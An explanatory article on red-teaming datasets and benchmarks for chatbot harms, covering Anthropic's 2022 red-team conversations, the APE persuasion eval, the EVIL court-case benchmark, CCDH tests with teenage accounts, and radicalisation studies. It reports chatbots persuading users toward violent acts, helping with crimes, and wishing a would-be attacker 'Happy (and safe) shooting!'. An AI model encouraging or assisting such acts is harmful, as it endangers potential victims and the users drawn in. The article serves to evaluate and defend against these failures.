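The number of attacks also overstates their variety. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of them. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, so they had a reason to work fast. Some reused a template that asked for an insult starting with a given letter and aimed at a given group, and they could make a new attack in seconds by changing the letter or the group. The adjustment for individual workers accounts for these people's effect on the comparison between chatbots, but it doesn't make the attacks more varied.

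The dataset is a poor guide to the worst that a skilled attacker could have done, even in 2022. No one asked for harmful computer code, for example, although the models had been trained partly on Python. Anthropic's staff, testing the models informally, also found successful types of attack that do not appear in the published data.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that open instructions lead people towards familiar or easy attacks. In their own study, each of 225 red teamers received a specific rule to make the chatbot break, along with a type of use and a level of aggression. When two evaluators differed sharply on the result, a third read their reasons and gave another judgement. Assigning rules spreads the attacks more evenly over the listed harms, but Ganguli and colleagues had kept their instructions open so that people might find harms that nobody had listed. Their reviewers' frequent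 use of the tag "Other" suggests that this sometimes worked. Ganguli and colleagues thought a combination of the two approaches might be best.

### Why Anthropic released the conversations

Ganguli and colleagues listed several risks of publishing nearly 39,000 attempts to make the models behave badly, many of them successful. Someone could use the data to train a harmful chatbot, attackers could learn about weaknesses in systems already in use, the text could upset readers, and journalists could pick out the nastiest replies and embarrass the company. The first risk had a recent precedent. In June 2022, an independent researcher had trained a model called GPT-4chan on posts from a notoriously racist message board and put it online.

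The team argued that releasing the conversations would help other researchers build classifiers, study attacks and develop automated red teaming. Few of them could afford to collect such data themselves. The workers alone had cost at least $60,000, and the team estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. A similar dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, had already been released and proved useful. Academics and representatives of three companies with deployed language models generally favoured release when the team consulted them. The team also removed the personal information that an automated filter found. They concluded that the benefits of release probably outweighed the harm, but regretted having no neutral forum in which to discuss the decision.

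Other developers did use the data for safety. Meta drew on it to train Llama 2-Chat, according to Harandizadeh and colleagues. The data has also become a standard test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* lists 995 prompts from the conversations, with results for 81 models, and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. The original workers could change tactics after a refusal, but the test's prompts are fixed, so a high score is weaker evidence of safety than withstanding a new attack by people.

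## Later tests aimed at encouragement of crime and assistance with it

Most of the crime-related attacks in Anthropic's dataset asked for help, and the workers' ratings did not record whether a chatbot had encouraged anyone to commit a crime. In June 2025 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, released the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which tests only for encouragement and is described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025).

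### Talking someone into a crime

APE instructs one model, the target, to persuade a user of a statement, such as that the user should join the terrorist group ISIS. A second model plays the user, who initially disagrees and whose belief in the statement is at most 20 out of 100. After each message from the target, an evaluator checks whether the message attempts to persuade, and another model detects refusals. The conversation normally lasts three rounds.

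The 600 statements range from harmless facts to 100 that the researchers class as "non-controversially harmful", which cover physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, the sexual assault of minors and torture. The researchers count an attempt to persuade whether or not it works, because an argument that fails with one person may succeed with another. Testing these arguments on real people would be unethical, and simulated users don't reliably show whether a real person would be persuaded.

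GPT-4o tried to persuade the user of 59 of the 100 harmful statements. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B almost always refused. In one conversation, the simulated user objected to the idea of hitting strangers with a wrench. GPT-4o-mini offered encouragement but no practical help, replying that carrying the wrench could make the user "a symbol of disruption" and give people a necessary wake-up call.

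Kowal and colleagues then turned the same 100 statements into requests for help with the acts themselves, and GPT-4o refused every one. A test of assistance alone would therefore have given it a perfect score on these subjects, even though it argued for most of the statements.

Some of the gap, though, may come from who seemed to be giving the instructions. In the persuasion runs, the harmful goal came from the system prompt, where a developer normally tells a model what to do. In the other runs, the user asked for help, and the system prompt described a research study with a helpful assistant.

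The main objection to APE as a test of encouragement also concerns this instruction. Ordinary chatbots have not normally been told to recruit their users, and APE doesn't show how often one would encourage a crime unprompted. Somebody has to write the instruction, and if that person is a recruiter for ISIS, the resulting message encourages the reader and assists the recruiter. APE also always pairs the target model with an unwilling listener, whereas a person who has half decided on a crime might need only a little agreement.

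The evaluator was fairly reliable. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a sample, with a kappa of 0.66, though kappa fell to 0.55 on the harmful statements. When five different models judged the same GPT-4o conversations, they found an attempt on 56% to 65% of the harmful statements. The evaluators of 2022-style attacks in the study by Wan and colleagues produced a much wider spread.

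In APE, attempts to persuade became rarer over ten rounds, as the conversations drifted to other subjects or into flattery. In 2022, by contrast, DeepMind had found that replies grew more offensive as conversations went on. The results may differ because APE's simulated user begins by objecting, while DeepMind's red model kept provoking the model it was testing.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a retest from February 2026, reports that recent GPT and Claude models complied with almost no requests to persuade on extreme topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any jailbreaking. Its predecessor had attempted persuasion on about 30% of the harmful statements, so newer models are not necessarily safer. All of the tested models are now out of date.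 OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and Google has released Gemini 4, and the retest can't show how either would behave.

### Requests built from court cases

The harmful statements in APE are about extreme acts, which few users are likely to raise. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, November 2025) introduced EVIL, a benchmark based instead on crimes in court records. It mainly measures assistance. Its 2,842 requests based on Chinese judgments and 2,905 based on American ones cover 269 offences in total.

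To write each request, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, retell the facts of a judgment in the offender's voice. A case about a clerk who stole from a shop might become "I work the till and I've been keeping some of the cash." Legal experts had listed 25 criminal intents for each country, such as preparing tools or pretending that the victim consented. The program picked one at random, and the model turned it into a question that fitted the story. People checked 300 requests from each country and judged more than 90% to be unlawful, coherent and faithful to the case.

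GPT-4o judged a reply safe if it gave no help or support. Separately, GPT-4o recorded whether the reply both warned the user of the consequences and suggested a lawful alternative.

| Model | Parameters | Safe, China | Safe, US | Warning and lawful alternative, China | Warning and lawful alternative, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 83% | 85% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 72% | 50% | 75% | 51% |
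| Qwen-3, reasoning | 8 billion | 76% | 44% | 78% | 50% |
| Mistral-3.1 | 24 billion | 33% | 46% | 58% | 53% |
| Magistral, reasoning | 24 billion | 15% | 25% | 30% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 63% | 59% | 72% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 671 billion | 56% | 53% | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | not public | 57% | 57% | 43% | 24% |
| o3-mini, reasoning | not public | 60% | 71% | 19% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | 66% | 58% | 67% | 50% |
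| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | not public | 68% | 68% | 70% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | not public | 82% | 67% | 83% | 60% |

In this table, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes reply more safely than other models and sometimes less safely. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the GPT and Gemini models are generations behind their makers' current ones.

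Llama-3.1 gave safe replies most often, mostly by refusing with little further comment. On the Chinese requests, 58% of Mistral-3.1's replies contained both a warning and a lawful alternative, but only 33% were safe. At least a quarter of its replies must therefore have included both and still helped with the crime. Such replies assist with crime without encouraging it, and a filter that used a stern tone to identify safe replies would let them through.

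GPT-4o helped with about 43% of these requests, yet it refused all 100 of APE's direct requests for help with atrocities. The kind of crime probably explains much of the difference. In both countries, the models the team analysed in detail gave safer replies about violent crimes than about non-violent ones. In the Chinese cases, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 tended to give safer replies the longer the sentence the court had imposed. Averaged over all the models, fewer than half of the replies about harbouring offenders were safe. For smuggling, illegal gambling, drug offences and disorderly conduct, the figure was below 60%.

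Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn from news and encyclopaedias, which focus on sensational crimes, and so have weaker safeguards against ordinary ones. Help with a minor offence is also harder to define, since a general answer about customs rules may be useful to both a smuggler and an honest importer. The headline rate gives rice smuggling, one of the published examples, the same weight as murder. That may be right for estimating how often chatbots help people break the law, because most crime is minor, but it could make the rate a very inaccurate estimate of harm.

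Part of EVIL comes close to testing for encouragement. Some of its requests concern the user's state of mind, including requests to strengthen their resolve to commit the offence. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe replies to requests about state of mind significantly more often than to requests about methods, places or times. However, this group also includes requests from people who want to play down their intentions after the fact, so the result doesn't measure encouragement alone.

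The researchers also added a phrase such as "As an elderly person" to each request. On the Chinese requests, GPT-4o's rate of safe replies was roughly four to seven percentage points lower for elderly users than for young adults. On the American requests, the rate was three to six and a half points lower for non-White users than for White users. Differences between men and women were not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues warn that criminals could pretend to belong to a group that gets more help, but the gaps are so small that most would gain little.

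DeepSeek-R1 wrote the requests and GPT-4o judged the replies, although both models were also being tested, which could have biased the results. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human raters more than 96% of the time, which reduces this concern. Errors of that size would make a failure rate of 2% unreliable, but they matter much less when the measured rate is 43%. The human check still doesn't show how useful the help was, since smuggling advice that would fail could count the same as advice that would work.

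### What the benchmark shows about training and size

Wang and colleagues tried to make Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1 safer by training them on widely used safety datasets. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, with direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse replies without building a separate preference model. They then ran the benchmark again.

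Supervised fine-tuning significantly lowered the rate of safe replies from Qwen-3 on the Chinese requests and from Llama-3.1 on both sets. Preference training did somewhat better, with modest gains for Qwen-3, but it didn't consistently reduce assistance.

The experiment suggests that developers can't fix these failures just by adding the existing datasets. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, which the team did not try. It also doesn't establish that safety examples teach models to help criminals. Both models had already been through their developers' own safety training, and further training of almost any kind can undo some of that training. The team also mixed the safety examples with UltraFeedback, a general collection of rated replies, which may have caused some of the damage.

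The table above also can't show whether larger models are safer. Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 both have 8 billion parameters, but their rates of safe replies to the American requests differ by 35 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 80 times as many parameters as either, and its rate falls between theirs. These models come from different companies, which used different data and safety training, and any of these differences could affect safety more than size does. OpenAI and Google don't publish parameter counts for their models in the table.

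APE also fails to isolate the effect of model size. Kowal and colleagues remark that smaller versions do especially badly on harmful subjects. GPT-4o-mini fits that pattern, but Llama 3.1 8B was among the models that refused almost everything. Isolating the effect of size would require training models of several sizes on the same data with the same method, and giving them all the same requests. Anthropic's 2022 comparison came closer to this than either later test.

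### Teenage accounts and planned attacks

APE and EVIL both used automated conversations or requests. In December 2025, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the news network CNN tested consumer chatbots by hand. According to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked for help with attacks such as bombing synagogues and assassinating politicians. CCDH published the results in March 2026 in the report *Killer Apps*.

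Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten chatbots tested: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The testers used 18 scenarios and collected 720 replies. On average, the chatbots assisted the user about three-quarters of the time and discouraged the user in 12% of cases. Only Claude and My AI refused most of the time.

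Claude accounts for most of the 12% average. It discouraged the user 76% of the time, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. If all ten chatbots gave the same number of replies, the other nine did so only about 5% of the time on average. My AI, then, mostly refused without trying to dissuade the user, much as Llama-3.1 did on EVIL.

Encouragement was much rarer than assistance. Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases, or about 1% of the total if each case was a single reply. The boundary between encouragement and assistance isn't sharp, however. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reports that DeepSeek wished a would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!" The phrase doesn't help an attacker, but it would count as encouragement on the definition used here because it treats the attack as something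 to enjoy.

Gizmodo points out that 720 replies is not a large experiment. If the replies were split evenly, each chatbot gave 72, so a measured rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because the testers tried each combination twice and two answers to the same question tend to be similar. The sample is large enough to distinguish Claude from the chatbots that usually helped, but too small to rank those chatbots against one another. The percentages also don't show how much of the information a teenager could have found with a search engine.

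Gizmodo describes My AI as little more than a repackaged ChatGPT, yet My AI usually refused, while ChatGPT was among the eight chatbots that usually helped. If Gizmodo is right, the instructions and filters a company adds to a model may matter as much as the model itself, though the two services may also have been running different versions. The figures are for the products as they were in December 2025, and the companies have since released new models.

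*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found similar gaps between companies. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's chatbot in May and June 2026 against the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. In about one in three attempts, the chatbot produced harmful content or helped to produce it. This rate and the earlier rate of three-quarters don't form a trend, because the audit covered fewer chatbots and different harms. In one case, the team put the same request to all four chatbots. Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start, and ChatGPT fell in between. In November 2026, ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that the US Government Accountability Office had also tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for assistance with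 crime.

### Users with a grievance

The CCDH testers played people who were already planning an attack. Somebody who is angry but has no plan yet may not ask for anything a chatbot should refuse. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (July 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, deals with such private conversations. It covers general-purpose chatbots and "companion" chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and looks at antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. ISD argues that many of these systems are built to agree with users and simulate human connection, which can make people trust them more.

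In *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, Slachmuijlder highlights two examples from that research in which a chatbot gave way or escalated after several exchanges. A test that stopped at the first reply could have missed both. Two examples can't show how often this happens, and in APE the attempts at persuasion became less frequent over time. But APE's simulated user opposed the idea from the start, whereas a user who already has a grievance gives an agreeable chatbot something to agree with.

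The Christchurch Call Foundation built its Elevate benchmark around this kind of user. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice also cite a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 as a reason for the work. The attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the shooting, and OpenAI did not contact the local police beforehand, even though its safety team had recommended it.

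By November 2026 the foundation had tested 11 chatbots. Mackenzie Rice, its principal strategic adviser, told Jankowicz (2026) in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that earlier safety work on terrorism had focused on operational help, such as planning attacks, making propaganda or developing weapons. Rice said the foundation wanted to study how a chatbot affects someone whose motivation is still forming.

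Elevate has two types of scenario, which correspond fairly closely to assistance and encouragement. In "exploration" scenarios, the user mainly seeks information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or hold back part of the answer. In "expression" scenarios, the user mainly airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid pushing them further towards an ideology. Elevate keeps the two apart so that a chatbot can't make up for encouraging people by being careful with information.

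The foundation chose three scoring criteria after workshops with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The most basic is that a chatbot must not endorse ideological escalation or introduce it unprompted. Human evaluators judge the conversations, and a chatbot fails a scenario if most of them decide that it failed.

When Jankowicz asked about people who are venting but not on a path to violence, Rice replied that both the workshop participants and the judges had disagreed about how much risk to tolerate. That is why the foundation didn't require a unanimous verdict.

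The voting rule can change the result greatly. Suppose three judges assess a set of borderline conversations, and each independently has a 40% chance of failing any given one. About 35% of the conversations would fail by majority vote, 6% if failure required all three judges to agree, and 78% if it required only one objection. The rule would hardly matter for a request to bomb a synagogue, because nearly every judge would vote the same way, but it may account for much of the measured failure rate when a lonely user complains about migrants.
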